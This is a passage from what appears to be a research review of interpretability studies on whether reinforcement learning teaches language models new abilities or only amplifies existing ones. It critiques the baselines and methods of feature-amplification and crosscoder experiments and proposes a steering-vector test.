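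Shi and colleagues then looked for features that were more active in the model trained with reinforcement learning on questions that only it answered correctly. Amplifying these features in the base model (50 in one case, 16 in the other) fixed 12% to 56% of those questions, across five question-answering tests. They infer that the base model had the knowledge but did not use it. But these are mostly multiple-choice questions with four or five options. If a disturbance made a model switch at random from a wrong option to a different one, it would be right a quarter to a third of the time. Only the 56%, on one science test, is far above that. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features would be a proper baseline.

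Other comparisons also mostly find reuse. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists earlier studies in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking entities, and DPO bypassed an ability without removing it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes attention heads (components that look up earlier tokens) that become important for reasoning only during post-training. But amplifying the same heads in the starting model produced similar changes in performance, so post-training may only make the model rely more on existing parts.

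The methods used to inspect a network can miss new features. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found that the features of fine-tuned adapters lay at about 74 degrees to the base model's, and that a dictionary trained on the base model failed to reconstruct them. A researcher who used only that dictionary would overlook much of what training had added. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained small models to play noughts and crosses, and concluded that reinforcement learning neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts. It read activations only at the last token of the prompt, in 11 of 28 layers, so it would have missed anything a model computed while writing its reasoning.

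### Models whose base never succeeded

Internal evidence would be most useful for tasks that the base model never solves, but there seems to be very little of it. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version that reinforcement learning had taught to call tools. The base model named a suitable tool on none of 100 prompts. Replacing its activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction of them led it to name a tool 6.8% of the time, averaged over 48 crosscoders, but it never produced the required format.

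Neither the 6.8% nor the 0% establishes whether the base model had the ability. The crosscoders were trained on both models, so they could have carried information from one to the other and affected the 6.8%. The 0% comes from one answer per prompt, always using the likeliest tokens, and Shportko and colleagues did not look for a prompt that would bring out tool use. They explicitly do not claim that reinforcement learning installed an ability the base model wholly lacked.

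The score is also lenient, since naming any tool listed in the prompt counts as correct. Amplifying one feature in the trained model raised this score by 65 points on 40 prompts. In the printed example, the amplified model makes up a user request to split a list of numbers into pairs, then calls the splitting tool. The feature appears to control whether the model writes a tool call at all, which is a matter of format and habit.

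The HAS puzzles would be a better subject, because training took Sun and colleagues' model from solving none of them to solving nearly all. A direct test would repeat that training with the weights frozen, training only one steering vector per layer and keeping the same switch from partial credit to full reward. If the vectors alone solved the puzzles, the frozen weights must have supplied the mechanism for tracking a partly matched pattern. If the vectors failed where full training succeeded, the skill probably required changes to the weights. The same test on a network with random weights would show how much the vectors can build without pre-training.
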